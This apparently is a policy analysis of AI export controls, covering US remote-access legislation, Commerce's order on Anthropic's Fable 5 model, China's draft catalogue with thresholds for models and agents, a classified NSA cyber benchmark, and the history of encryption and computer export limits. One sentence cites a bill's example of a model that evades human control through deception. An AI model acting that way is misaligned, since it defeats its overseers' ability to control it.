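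The *Remote Access Security Act*, as the House passed it, would let the Commerce Department regulate a foreign person's access over a network to any item under US export jurisdiction. The Secretary would first have to determine that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. This wording could easily cover a hosted model. The Secretary could use a capability evaluation to support the determination, although the House text does not mention evaluations.

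Senators introduced a narrower bill, the *Remote Access Security Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), in December 2025. It applies only when foreign persons connected with China or other specified countries access items on the control list through rented computing infrastructure. Some of its examples of serious risk resemble the categories in a dangerous capability evaluation. They include training a model that substantially lowers the barrier to making weapons of mass destruction, finds and exploits software flaws automatically, or evades human control through deception.

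Yet this version would probably not have covered Fable 5, because its users were customers of a finished model and rented no infrastructure. The bill also gives the example of access to capabilities "primarily designed for offensive cyberspace operations", but Anthropic offered Fable 5 for general use. The control list has had no entry for weights since the removal of 4E091. The bill sets no test or threshold for deciding when a model "substantially lowers" a barrier, so a developer could not use it to classify a model. The new authority would expire after ten years.

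Mayer Brown argues that the legislation reflects a judgement that BIS needs more authority to regulate remote access. A bill that has not become law is weak evidence of what an older law means, because legislators sometimes write bills to remove doubt, but the sponsors of the Senate bill acknowledged the gap. *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, 2025) states that the 2018 Act "does not explicitly address remote access". Together with the statutory definition and BIS's own opinions, this acknowledgement makes it more likely than not that ordinary use of a hosted model is not an export under current law.

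### The two powers Lutnick cited

In the letter, Lutnick cited a statute on emerging technologies and a regulation on foreign military intelligence. Just Security had guessed, before the text became public, that the legal basis concerned weapons of mass destruction.

The U.S. Code's *§ 4817* requires Commerce to control emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. It allows interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export", which describes an is-informed letter almost exactly. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that an export control expert told Reuters Commerce had never used the power before.

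But the power applies to technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". That subsection requires a process involving several departments, which must consider how the technology is developing abroad, how controls would affect its development at home, and whether controls would work. The process must also include a public comment period. On the most natural reading, the government must identify a technology this way before it can use letters to control it quickly. This reading leaves the power with a purpose, because officials could complete the process once for a broad class of AI models and send letters about individual models later. That would also answer Commerce if it argued that an interim control would be of little use in an emergency if it had to wait for public comments.

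The four House members who wrote to Lutnick asked whether he had followed this process. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, partly answered them in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he told a House committee that the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, because is-informed letters do not follow the same procedure as licence applications. His answer does not explain how Commerce met the separate statutory requirement to identify the technology first, though it may be true of letters under the military-intelligence regulation.

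Kessler also said the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", and that CAISI, another part of Commerce, carried out such assessments. The statute would allow Commerce to use an evaluation this way, since the process can draw on public and classified information. A good test result could help show that a class of models is essential to national security, but it could not replace the consultation and the comment period.

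Another, less discussed limit in section 4817 bars Commerce from using this power over technology described in section 1702(b) of the same title, which protects "informational materials" from certain presidential controls. Because the statute Lutnick cited incorporates this protection, Harvard Law Review is too broad in treating it as a limit on sanctions that export regulations lack. The Anthropic customer that sued over the order argued that Fable 5 and its outputs are informational materials. If a court agreed, Commerce could not rely on section 4817 to restrict the model, whatever its test scores.

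Under the regulation *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may tell a company that it needs a licence for "specific exports" because of an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia, Belarus and Venezuela. Military intelligence here means intelligence or reconnaissance organisations of the armed forces, such as Russia's GRU. BIS does not have to consult the public first, and it can act on any item subject to the regulations, including one that is not on the control list.

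Evidence of a model's hacking ability is relevant because it helps explain why the GRU might want the model and how much harm would follow. But the risk also depends on whether the GRU would get access, which this evidence does little to establish. Access depends on how the provider checks its customers. Lutnick's worldwide requirement is also hard to reconcile with the words "specific exports". The best defence of it is that someone working for the GRU can open an account from Canada under a false name, and Anthropic could not distinguish that person from a genuine customer there. But that person could equally pose as an American, and the order left Americans free to use both models.

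BIS reviews licence applications under this regulation with a presumption of denial. That makes sense for a sale to Russian military intelligence, but under the June order as written, the same presumption would have applied to Anthropic's request to let a Canadian employee use Fable 5.

Neither power changes the definition of an export. Even if Commerce had followed the identification process and shown an unacceptable risk, it would still have had to establish that remote use counted as an export. BIS has nonetheless treated the episode as leverage. Kessler told the committee that companies now know the agency has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models if they do not follow the voluntary pathway in the June executive order.

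### A temporary entry with a published threshold

Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could replace private letters with a published control. Once Commerce had identified the technical parameters of concern, it could put them in the 0Y521 series, a holding category for sensitive items not yet listed elsewhere on the control list. The Y stands for one of five letters, such as D for software (0D521) or E for technology (0E521).

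The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774* allows Commerce to list an item only if the Defense and State Departments agree and the item either provides at least a significant military or intelligence advantage to the United States or warrants control for foreign policy reasons. An entry can describe the item by model number or by a broader term that applies to more than one company. For AI, the broader term could be a score. For example, an entry might cover the unpublished weights of any model that solves more than a stated share of a named set of hacking tasks, with given tools and a given number of attempts.

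The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (2012), which created the series, required a licence for exports to every country except Canada, with case-by-case review. Both terms are milder than those that applied to Anthropic in June. An entry lasts one year unless BIS extends it or moves the item to a permanent entry. A one-year limit would suit a capability threshold, since a score that only the best model reaches in January may be ordinary by December.

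BIS used the series in August 2016 to control a type of target and the related technology. Within a year, the government proposed a longer-term classification to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear export controls. The regulations required such a proposal, according to a later Federal Register notice. If BIS followed the same course with an AI threshold, other governments would have to accept the test behind it, which they could hardly do if its contents were secret.

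Unlike the June letter, a 0Y521 entry would give every developer the same published rule. It would work best for closed weights that a company wanted to send abroad or share with foreign staff. Open weights would still fall under the published-information exclusion, and BIS would still need to explain convincingly how a company exports a model that never leaves its servers.

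## Capability thresholds in China's draft export catalogue and the US classified benchmark

In October 2026 China published a draft export list that would restrict AI models and agents above stated numerical thresholds. Chinese developers can read most of the draft rule, though it may never take effect in its present form. In the United States, a designation under Executive Order 14409 already exists and also depends on a capability threshold, but that threshold is classified, so American developers cannot read it. The US threshold has no effect in export law.

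### Announcement No. 48

China's export catalogue lists prohibited technologies, which companies cannot export, and restricted ones, which they can export only with a licence. The government has revised the catalogue several times since 2001, and not only for safety reasons. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), a translation by a Georgetown University research centre, notes that the July 2025 revision added technologies for making lithium-ion batteries, and takes this as a sign that China was confident of leading the world in them.

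The Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology published the draft revision on 16 October as Announcement No. 48 (*商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026). It would add 40 technologies to the catalogue, of which 23 concern AI and the rest biomedicine and solar power. The AI items cover large models, agents (AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with software tools), computing clusters and information processing. Of the 40 technologies, China would prohibit the export of 14 and restrict the export of 26, according to a ministry spokesperson's answers to questions, which Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻, 2026) published in *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术*.

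The ministries invited public comment until 15 November, including on the technical indicators. It is unclear whether a final catalogue has followed. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) found neither an amended draft nor a final text on 28 October, and China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) still described the controls as proposed on 2 November, but both dates fall before the comment period closed.

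One part of the announcement, a registration requirement, took effect immediately and covers exports already under way. Until a revised catalogue comes into force, anyone exporting a technology on the draft list must first register the export with the Ministry of Commerce, stating the recipient, destination country, intended use and expected price. The two ministries require registration when a company transfers ownership of a technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under the ownership or control of a foreign entity. The Ministry of Commerce can also require it in other cases by notifying the exporter. This power resembles the American is-informed letter, except that it imposes a registration requirement rather than a licence requirement.

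Rong (荣, 2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, traces the clause on foreign control to Manus, an AI agent company that developed its technology in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025 and then agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. Chinese regulators prohibited the deal in April 2026, and Manus abandoned it in August. Such a sale can change who owns the technology without any model weights crossing a border.

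Companies began registering within a week. An account affiliated with the state broadcaster reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered models for open release and overseas licensing, according to ChinaTechNews.com Staff in *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). MiniMax confirmed its registration to the Hong Kong stock exchange on 23 October. The registration covered recently released models and others the company expected to release, according to Yicai (第一财经, 2026) in *MINIMAX*.

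MiniMax did not have to show that its unreleased models met a threshold. The spokesperson said that exporters should judge for themselves whether a technology must be registered, and a cautious company can register whenever it is in doubt. Registering unnecessarily does little harm, but a wrong judgement will have much more serious consequences once the same list determines which exports need a licence and which are banned.

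### Size, computation and rank

The draft restricts the core technology of a large model that meets any one of three tests: its training used at least 10^26 operations, it has at least 2 trillion parameters, or its capability has reached a "globally leading level", which means the world's top ten. Rong and Token Runner, which worked from the annex to the announcement, give the same three tests. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (财新网, 2026) also reports the 2 trillion figure.

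The computation threshold, 10^26 operations, is the same as in the United States' abandoned 2025 entry for model weights. The parameter test will often matter more, because most of the largest Chinese models are mixtures of experts, which use only a small part of their parameters on each token. Meituan's LongCat-2.0, for example, has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses about 48 billion per token, according to *70天超10款模型* (IT之家 [ITHome], 2026). At six operations per active parameter per token, Meituan would have to train it on about 350 trillion tokens to reach that threshold. A model that used 2 trillion parameters on every token would reach it after about 8 trillion tokens.

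A developer of a sparse model could exceed the parameter threshold with a small fraction of the restricted amount of computation. Rong counts total parameters and lists Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 as above the threshold. ITHome gives 2.8 trillion parameters for Kimi K3 and 2.4 trillion for Qwen3.8-Max. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion, is below the threshold. If the ministries counted only active parameters, the test would restrict far fewer models.

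A developer can calculate both numbers before training starts, as it could with the American entry, though neither measures what a model can do.

Under the top-ten test, according to Token Runner's account of the annex, a model qualifies if it ranks in the global top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export. This is the closest either country has come to writing an evaluation result into an export list. However, the definition as reported does not specify an evaluation or a body to run one, so in practice the operators of public leaderboards, some of them foreign companies, would produce the rankings that determine whether a Chinese developer needs a licence.

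Leaderboards rank models differently, and the definition does not specify which one applies. A model might rank eighth on a coding test and fourteenth on a general one. Operators also differ in what they list. If a leaderboard ranks several versions of the same American model separately, a Chinese model can drop out of the top ten without any new competitor appearing. The ministries could remove most of this uncertainty by specifying the leaderboard, the ranking date and how to count versions. They asked for comments on details of this sort.

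Even a well-defined rank would measure how a model compares with others, not how dangerous it is. Suppose every leading model became twice as good at breaking into computer networks. The test would still restrict at most ten models, and it would not restrict the eleventh, which might be more dangerous than today's best. A model's rank can also change while its weights stay the same. ITHome, citing a Korean newspaper, reports that nine Chinese companies released ten models between June and mid-August. At that pace, a model may stay in the top ten for only weeks.

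A ranking test makes more sense if the purpose is to protect a lead. Buyers can find many substitutes of the same quality for the thirtieth-ranked model but few for one in the top ten, so the test roughly accounts for foreign availability. The ministry's spokesperson promised to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced. The ranking test would automatically stop covering a model once enough others overtook it, whereas officials would have to amend the computation and parameter thresholds.

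### The thresholds for agents

For agents, the draft comes closer to a capability evaluation. An agent technology needs a licence if it reaches the level set for any one of three abilities. Rong gives the fullest account of the figures. Token Runner confirms the 20 steps, 60 agents and 200 tools, but only Rong gives the percentages and the time limit.

| Ability | Scale | Performance |
|---|---|---|
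| Planning | Breaks a task into a chain of at least 20 subtasks | At least 80% accuracy in breaking up the task, and 90% success on subtasks |
| Coordination | At least 60 agents working at once | At most twice the time a single agent takes, and at least 85% consistency |
| Tool use | At least 200 third-party tools | At least 90% accuracy in choosing a tool, and 90% success when combining three or more |

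The meaning of these figures depends on the test. The 90 per cent success rate on subtasks, for example, could describe two very different agents. If it applies to each subtask separately, an agent at the threshold completes a chain of 20 only about 12 per cent of the time (0.9^20), assuming that failures are independent and the agent cannot recover from one. If the ministries mean that the agent must finish 90 per cent of whole chains, it needs a success rate of about 99.5 per cent on each subtask under the same assumptions.

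The difficulty of the subtasks matters as much as their number. Almost any recent agent can carry out 20 steps of renaming files, but far fewer can carry out 20 steps of an attack on a defended network. The reported thresholds don't specify which tasks to use, so a company could report results on hard tasks to stay out of the catalogue, or on easy ones to advertise its agent.

The tool-use figures have a similar problem. If an agent chooses the right tool 90 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it will choose three in a row correctly about 73 per cent of the time. The requirement for combining tools is therefore the stricter of the two, and it implies at least 96.5 per cent accuracy on each choice, before counting any mistakes in using the tools. The number of tools an agent supports also depends partly on how many connections its developer has written, which has little to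 do with the agent's intelligence.

Rong describes a separate set of three conditions, all of which must be met, for agents that make rapid decisions in changing situations. Such an agent must plan at least 20 steps deep or run at least ten agents at once, control at least ten units with a delay of no more than 200 milliseconds, and outperform 90 per cent of humans on standard game benchmarks. Rong believes the conditions are aimed at military uses, but notes that they might also apply to the decision engines Chinese companies have built to play *StarCraft II* and *Honor of Kings*. The delay depends on hardware as well as software, so an engine could meet that condition on one customer's servers but not on another's.

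The draft would go further and prohibit exports of agents that reach these performance levels if their special or main use is in critical infrastructure, defence or core government work. It would also prohibit exports of large models that are trained on what China classes as its "core data" and then offered as a service, regardless of their performance.

### Dangerous abilities listed by function

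The two entries in the draft that deal most directly with hacking define technology by its function. China would prohibit exports of technology for AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code, and would require a licence to export technology for AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities. In answers published by Wallstreetcn, the spokesperson said malicious-code technology could be used against critical infrastructure and defence systems, and could cause harm if non-state groups obtained it. The tests of size and rank lack this kind of reason based on danger.

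A description by function can cover far too much. Nearly every capable language model can write some malicious code and find some flaws. Even Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5 could reproduce the exploit that Amazon's researchers got from Fable 5. If these abilities alone triggered the restriction, China would be banning exports of most general-purpose models. That cannot be the intention, since the spokesperson said the vast majority of AI technologies would remain free to export.

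The ministries more likely mean technology built for these purposes, such as a system that rewrites malware until antivirus programs stop recognising it. On that reading, the ban would not cover a general model that was excellent at writing malware but not built for it, though a foreign buyer with the weights would get the same help. The entry could close this gap with a capability evaluation, covering any model that produces working malware for a stated share of a set of protected targets, with given tools and a given number of attempts. But publishing enough detail for exporters to apply the test would also help malware writers measure their progress.

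The ministries' decision to ban one hacking ability and license the other probably reflects the balance of legitimate and harmful uses more than the amount of harm each ability can do. Finding a flaw is often the first step of an attack, but it is also routine work for defenders, who have few legitimate uses for malware that changes its form.

### Hosted access and open weights

China's draft clearly distinguishes remote access to a model from export of its technology, a distinction that causes much trouble under American law. The spokesperson said the test is whether restricted technology moves out of China. A company that offers foreigners a restricted model through a programming interface, an app, a website or a software subscription is not exporting the model's technology. A company that installs the model on servers abroad is exporting it, although it can get an automatic licence if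 it keeps the model on its own overseas cloud. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) likewise reports that the controls cover overseas deployment but not access through programming interfaces.

The spokesperson described the exemption in reference to models in the restricted class, while ChinaTechNews.com Staff describe it more broadly as applying to models subject to the controls. The published answer leaves open whether a company could offer foreigners hosted access to a prohibited model, such as one trained on core data. The spokesperson also exempted "lightweight" deployment on local devices, which gives foreigners some form of the model itself, but did not specify the size at which a model stops being lightweight.

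The exemption for hosted access leaves a large gap in protection against misuse. A criminal abroad could use the best Chinese model through an app without any licence, while a hospital in Jakarta would need the ministry's permission to run the same model on its own servers to keep patients' records private. The rule makes more sense as a way to keep control of technology. A customer with only hosted access cannot take the weights apart, retrain them or resell them, and the Chinese developer can cut the customer off. Lutnick's June order took almost the opposite approach by restricting foreigners' use of models whose weights had never left Anthropic's servers.

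The draft also excludes technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. By Rong's reading, this exempts the open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max despite their size, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro despite its place in the top ten. The exclusion does not cover ERNIE 5.0, whose weights Baidu has not released.

For models not yet released, Caixin reports that open releases can receive automatic licences, and the spokesperson said that exporters would in effect be cleared as soon as they filed. A Chinese developer would therefore have to apply before posting the weights of a restricted model, while an American developer can usually post weights without asking anyone. The Chinese government would learn of each release beforehand and could later make approval less automatic. Automatic licensing would also make it easier to release weights openly, which is the form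 of export most useful to a malicious buyer.

### The classified benchmark in Executive Order 14409

The US threshold is based on dangerous capabilities. Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, which President Trump issued in June 2026, provides for a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) determines whether a model crosses the threshold and becomes a covered frontier model. Developers that take part give the government up to 30 days of early access to a model. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement.

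Under this arrangement one named official decides, whereas the Chinese draft leaves open who does. The NSA also knows more than a leaderboard operator about what an attacker needs. It can use real networks and unpatched flaws to build tests that no one could safely publish, and developers cannot train a model on tasks they have never seen. But the agency is not impartial, since it had reportedly pressed for export controls on Anthropic before the June order.

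When the process was due in August, the government withheld the benchmark and its threshold, and both remain classified. Developers therefore cannot look up the tasks a model must complete, the tools and number of attempts it is allowed, or the score that makes it a covered frontier model. Outsiders also cannot tell whether the NSA has applied the same threshold to every company or changed it between models. The framework has already led to a lawsuit.

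The government could classify only the benchmark's tasks and disclose the kinds of task, the number of attempts, the tools and the margin of error, just as examiners in most professions publish a syllabus but keep the questions secret. Developers could then build a similar test and estimate their own result. They would remain unsure only about models close to the threshold. Disclosure would also give some help to a developer that wanted to train its model to score just below the threshold.

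The US benchmark also measures only cyber capability, so a model would not become a covered frontier model because it could guide someone through making a pathogen. China's tests of size, computation and rank do not measure that ability either, though the biomedical part of the draft catalogue would prohibit exports of certain technologies for working with disease-causing microbes.

### Turning a designation into an export classification

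The NSA director's determination that a model is a covered frontier model does not add it to the control list. The designation alone would not require Anthropic, for example, to get a licence to send the model's weights to a subsidiary in Dublin. The weights would probably stay in the residual class EAR99 until the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote an entry for them.

BIS could write that entry under the 2018 Act, for instance in the temporary 0Y521 series. Most of the control could be written in one sentence covering "the unpublished weights of any covered frontier model". The remaining decisions are harder. A developer may produce dozens of versions of a model during and after training, and customers may train some of them further, so BIS would have to specify whether a designation applies to one set of weights or to everything derived from it. It would also have to choose the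 destinations and the policy for reviewing applications. If it wanted to restrict hosted access as well, the rule would be harder to write because answering a prompt is probably not an export.

The developer would also need formal notice of the classification, since it can hardly comply with one it doesn't know about. From the date of that notice, showing the weights to a foreign employee in San Francisco could be an unlicensed deemed export. The developer would also need a way to have the classification lifted, and it would be difficult to argue for this on grounds of foreign availability if the applicant could not run the government's test on a Chinese rival's model.

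Participation is the biggest obstacle. Developers now submit models voluntarily, and a designation carries no licence requirement. If it did, a company that submitted its model early would risk losing foreign customers and the help of its own foreign staff, a risk it could avoid by not submitting. Fewer developers would volunteer, and the NSA might never test the most dangerous models. To prevent this, BIS would need mandatory testing or a credible threat against developers who refuse. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, hinted at such a threat in July, but it would depend on officials' discretion, which a legal trigger is supposed to replace.

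### One model under both systems

A closed model with the dimensions of LongCat-2.0 would have 1.6 trillion parameters, use 48 billion of them at a time and be trained on 40 trillion tokens. A Chinese developer could calculate before training that this would take about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, some 12 per cent of the draft's compute limit. The parameter count is also below the draft's limit. If these were the only tests, the developer could promise a bank in Singapore a copy of the weights a year in advance.

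The ranking makes that promise risky. If the finished model comes eighth on one public leaderboard and twelfth on another, the developer must judge for itself whether the model is a restricted technology. Under the present duty, it would be sensible to register before sending the weights. Under the draft catalogue, if adopted, the developer would probably apply for a licence. Two months later, newer models might have pushed the same model outside the top ten on both leaderboards, and it would then need no licence on this ground. Meanwhile, the developer could freely sell the bank hosted access, and could post the weights publicly with an automatic licence.

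If the bank also wants an agent, the developer has to run more tests. The developer can count the 200 tools and measure how often the agent chooses the right one, but has to invent the tasks. If the model is also good at finding flaws in the bank's software, the developer has to decide whether it is exporting technology for vulnerability discovery. A score would not help with that decision, because the entry describes a function.

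Suppose a company in California has built the same model. The company cannot tell from the parameter count or the amount of computation whether the model meets the NSA's threshold. It can run its own hacking exercises and find that the model solves, say, 70 per cent of them, but it cannot convert that figure into a result on the classified benchmark. It could submit the model and wait up to 30 days for the government to examine it, but by then it would already have paid for all of the training.

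The Singapore sale would normally need no export licence, whether or not the model is covered. The Californian company could send the weights, sell hosted access or publish the file. But Commerce could still send it a letter the next day. Anthropic received such a letter three days after releasing Fable 5, even though it had let the government test the model before launch.

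## Numerical export thresholds for encryption, computers and missiles

The US government set numerical export thresholds for encryption software, fast computers and missiles long before anyone proposed one for AI models. An exporter could compare its product's design with the threshold and usually know whether it needed a licence. The thresholds for encryption and computers soon became outdated because ordinary commercial products kept exceeding them.

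### The 40-bit allowance

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a string of binary digits, or bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possibilities, about 1.1 trillion. An eavesdropper can try them all, which is called a brute-force search. If the encryption method has no flaw that offers a shortcut, the length of the key determines how long the search takes.

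Until 1983, every export of encryption needed its own licence from the State Department, which classed encryption as a munition. The National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), a chapter of a study requested by Congress, compares munitions licensing with the Commerce Department's system. The State Department could refuse a licence on very general grounds, had no deadline, and could ignore whether similar products were available abroad. Exporters could not challenge a refusal in court. Commerce had to decide within 120 days, on specific grounds, and take foreign availability into account. Software companies therefore wanted their products on the Commerce list.

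Software publishers got part of what they wanted in an agreement between the Bush administration and the Software Publishers Association, which Reason's *Code Words* (1992) dates to 17 July 1992. Mass-market programs could move to the Commerce list if they used the RC2 or RC4 algorithm with a 40-bit key. The National Research Council's committee could not find an analytical basis for the figure of 40 and thought it was most likely a political compromise. The State Department set out the detailed conditions in a newsletter, so it could change them without asking for public comment.

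Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, doubt that the compromise pleased either side. They estimate that a personal computer of 1992 could find a 40-bit key in about a month. That looks too fast, since the computer would have needed to try at least 200,000 keys a second, a quarter of what an $83,000 graphics computer managed four years later. Even if the search took longer, a company that wanted to protect its personnel files for decades could hardly rely on 40 bits.

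The intelligence agencies had a different worry, that widespread use of 40-bit encryption would cost them much of their ability to sort through traffic. Their interception equipment has a fraction of a second to select which messages to record, which is too little time to break even a weak code. The harm they feared therefore depended heavily on how many people encrypted their messages, which a limit on key length did not measure.

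The State Department used a simple "vector test" to check that a program qualified. It sent the company a sample text and a key, and the company sent back the text as encrypted by its program. If this matched the known answer, the program applied the permitted algorithm correctly. The result did not depend on the tester's skill or persistence.

### 56 bits in exchange for key recovery

Researchers soon showed publicly how weak a 40-bit key was, and the National Research Council describes two cases. In the summer of 1995, Damien Doligez of the French research institute INRIA recovered a message sent to Netscape's online shop in "secure" mode. He searched just over half the possible keys in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers. In January 1996, an MIT student did the same in eight days on a single $83,000 graphics computer.

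The committee recommended making products that used the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the federal government's own standard since 1977, easy to export. DES has a 56-bit key, which allows 2^16, or 65,536, times as many possible keys as a 40-bit key. The student's computer would have needed 15 days to test every 40-bit key and, at the same speed, about 2,700 years to test every 56-bit key.

On 30 December 1996, the Clinton administration moved all but specifically military encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce list. *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), a rule from the Bureau of Export Administration (now BIS), kept a fast review, including the vector test, for 40-bit mass-market programs. It also let companies export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop or sell products with "key recovery", which would allow officials with legal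 authority to read a user's messages without the user's cooperation or knowledge. These companies had to submit a business plan with milestones and renew their permission every six months. Products that already had key recovery could use keys of any length.

The government was now using the key-length limit partly as a bargaining tool. A company with an approved plan could export a 56-bit program, while a rival without one needed a licence for an identical program. Commerce bargained in a similar way in June 2026, when it lifted the order on Fable 5 after Anthropic made commitments about how it would release future models.

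President Clinton also determined that encryption exports might harm national security even where comparable products were available abroad, which ruled out foreign availability as an argument against the controls. He said the government could not discuss foreign availability in public or in court without revealing classified information. A government that based an export rule on a classified AI benchmark could give the same reason for refusing to compare an American model with its foreign rivals.

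### Code-breaking contests and the end of the key-length limits

Four weeks after the new rule, the company RSA Data Security offered prizes for breaking messages encrypted with keys of various lengths. Goldberg (1997), a graduate student at Berkeley, announced in *Last nail for US crypto export policy?* that he had won the 40-bit contest in just under three and a half hours. He used about 250 idle university workstations to test 100 billion keys an hour. He was fairly lucky to find the right key after trying only about a third of them, since a full search would have taken 11 hours. According to Clayton, a Cambridge researcher, a group organised from Zurich needed only a few minutes longer than Goldberg, using about 1,200 machines. Neumann (1997), in *48-bit RC5 code broken*, reported that the same group went on to find a 48-bit key in 312 hours with 3,500 computers.

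The 56-bit standard, DES, took longer to break. CBS News (1998) reports that the cryptographer Rocke Verser led thousands of computers across the internet in a five-month effort that broke a DES message in June 1997. A larger network later cut the time to 39 days. In July 1998, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil liberties group, broke DES in 56 hours with a machine it had built for less than $250,000.

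The EFF machine tested 88 billion keys a second. In 56 hours it covered about a quarter of the 7.2 × 10^16 possible keys, so a full search would have taken nine and a half days. At the same rate, trying every key would have taken about 12 seconds for a 40-bit cipher and about 10^20 years for a 128-bit one. EFF (1999) reports that in January 1999 the machine, working with a network of nearly 100,000 personal computers, broke another DES message in 22 hours and 15 minutes.

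EFF built the machine to influence policy. US officials had said that governments could not read DES messages, or that doing so would take months on networks costing millions of dollars. EFF's director predicted that the demonstration would lead the government to reverse its policy. The government partly did so two months later, on 16 September 1998, when the White House's *Administration Updates Encryption Policy* (1998) announced that companies could export 56-bit products without a key recovery plan.

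The machine may have played a smaller role than the timing suggests. In its statement that day, the White House credited "several months of intensive dialogue" with industry, the police and privacy groups, and much of that dialogue probably took place before July. Earlier demonstrations had also achieved little on their own. Doligez and the MIT student broke 40-bit keys well before the rule of December 1996, but officials still kept 40 bits as the limit for companies that made no promises about key recovery.

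The intelligence agencies also had reason to be unmoved, because they wanted exports they could read, and a contest winner who broke an exportable code showed that they could break it too. The National Research Council notes that many observers already assumed the NSA would approve only what it could easily defeat. The demonstrations mattered more to customers, who learned that the products they were buying gave poor protection. By the time the government freed 56-bit exports, Diffie and Landau write, users around the world already wanted 128 bits, which cost almost nothing extra to provide.

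Diffie and Landau give most weight to the internet when they explain why the government gave way, because it created demand for encryption and made software harder to stop at a border. Programmers around the world were writing open-source software together, so there was often no single manufacturer to license. The armed forces wanted to save money by buying commercial software, and companies would not build strong encryption into their products if they could not export them. Diffie and Landau also mention a free speech lawsuit by the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein. Although Diffie had said in 1998 that with the EFF machine "the game changes forever", they do not list the contests among the reasons.

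Foreign competition is harder to weigh. Critics of the controls often cited one company's survey, which had found 1,181 encryption products worldwide, including American ones, by March 1996. But the National Research Council found that very few foreign companies sold ordinary software with encryption built in, and it concluded that the controls had slowed the spread of encryption. Foreign rivals were therefore mostly a future threat in 1996, but by 1999 the administration treated the threat as real. In *Preserving America's Privacy and Security in the Next Century* (Cohen, Reno and colleagues, 1999), the Defense and Commerce Secretaries, the Attorney General and the White House budget director cited the "growing sophistication of foreign encryption products" as one reason the old balance was failing.

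Congress applied the most direct pressure. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* describes how industry and privacy groups lobbied for looser controls. In 1999, five House committees approved versions of a bill to relax them, some of them contradictory. On 16 September, as the bill headed to the House floor, the administration announced its own relaxation. Diffie and Landau call this a capitulation, but one that let officials keep control of the rules, which they would have lost if Congress had changed the law.

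The new regulations took effect on 14 January 2000. A company could now sell a retail encryption product with a key of any length to almost anyone outside seven countries that the United States accused of supporting terrorism. It first had to submit the product for a technical review, which the government was supposed to finish within 30 days. For non-retail products, the licence requirement depended mainly on whether the customer was a government. After the sale, companies still had to report many exports of products with keys over 64 bits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. The European Union ended most of its internal controls in June 2000, and the United States matched it the next month by relaxing controls on exports to EU members and several other countries.

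Industry, Congress and foreign governments did more than the code-breaking contests to end the key-length limits on encryption exports. The contests made the limits hard to defend, because officials could no longer tell foreign customers such as banks that 40- or 56-bit keys would protect them. This suggests that publicly showing an AI export threshold to be wrong may not change it until exporters start losing customers.

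### Computer speed

For computers, the government used composite theoretical performance, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Engineers could calculate it from a machine's specifications. *Export Controls*, a 1998 report by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), explains that a higher figure indicated more raw speed but not how well a machine would run a particular program.

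From January 1996, the rules sorted countries into four tiers. The third tier included China, Russia, India and Israel. An exporter could send these countries a computer of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence if the buyer was a civilian, but only up to 2,000 if the buyer might be military. After the 1996 rules raised the thresholds, the number of computer licences fell from 395 in the 1995 fiscal year to 42 in 1997, according to GAO.

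By the summer of 2000, the civilian limit for the third tier was 20,000 MTOPS, and in August President Clinton raised it to 28,000 for both civilian and military buyers. He raised it again to 85,000 in January 2001, and President Bush set it at 190,000 a year later. The limit had risen 27-fold in six years, doubling about every 15 months.

GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), a second report published that December, examined how officials had chosen the 28,000 MTOPS limit. Officials had asked companies how fast mass-market computers would be within six months. The companies expected to sell a four-processor computer rated at about 24,000 MTOPS and, early in 2001, an eight-processor one rated at 26,000. Officials judged that nobody could control computers sold in such large quantities, so they set the limit just above those ratings.

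This method accounted for foreign availability but not for what the newly permitted computers could do. Congress had required the President to report on every potential military use of machines up to the new limit. A study for the Defense and Commerce Departments had found 172 military applications that people had run on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, 47 of them on machines between the old limit and the new one. The President's report covered 22. Even the full count doesn't measure danger, because an application that someone ran on a 25,000 MTOPS machine might have run on a slower one. But GAO had already told Congress in May 2000 that the executive branch had not clearly said which security interests it was protecting at each level of performance. If a government set an AI threshold by the same method, it would raise the limit whenever freely available models improved, even if they had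 just become good enough to help with a serious attack.

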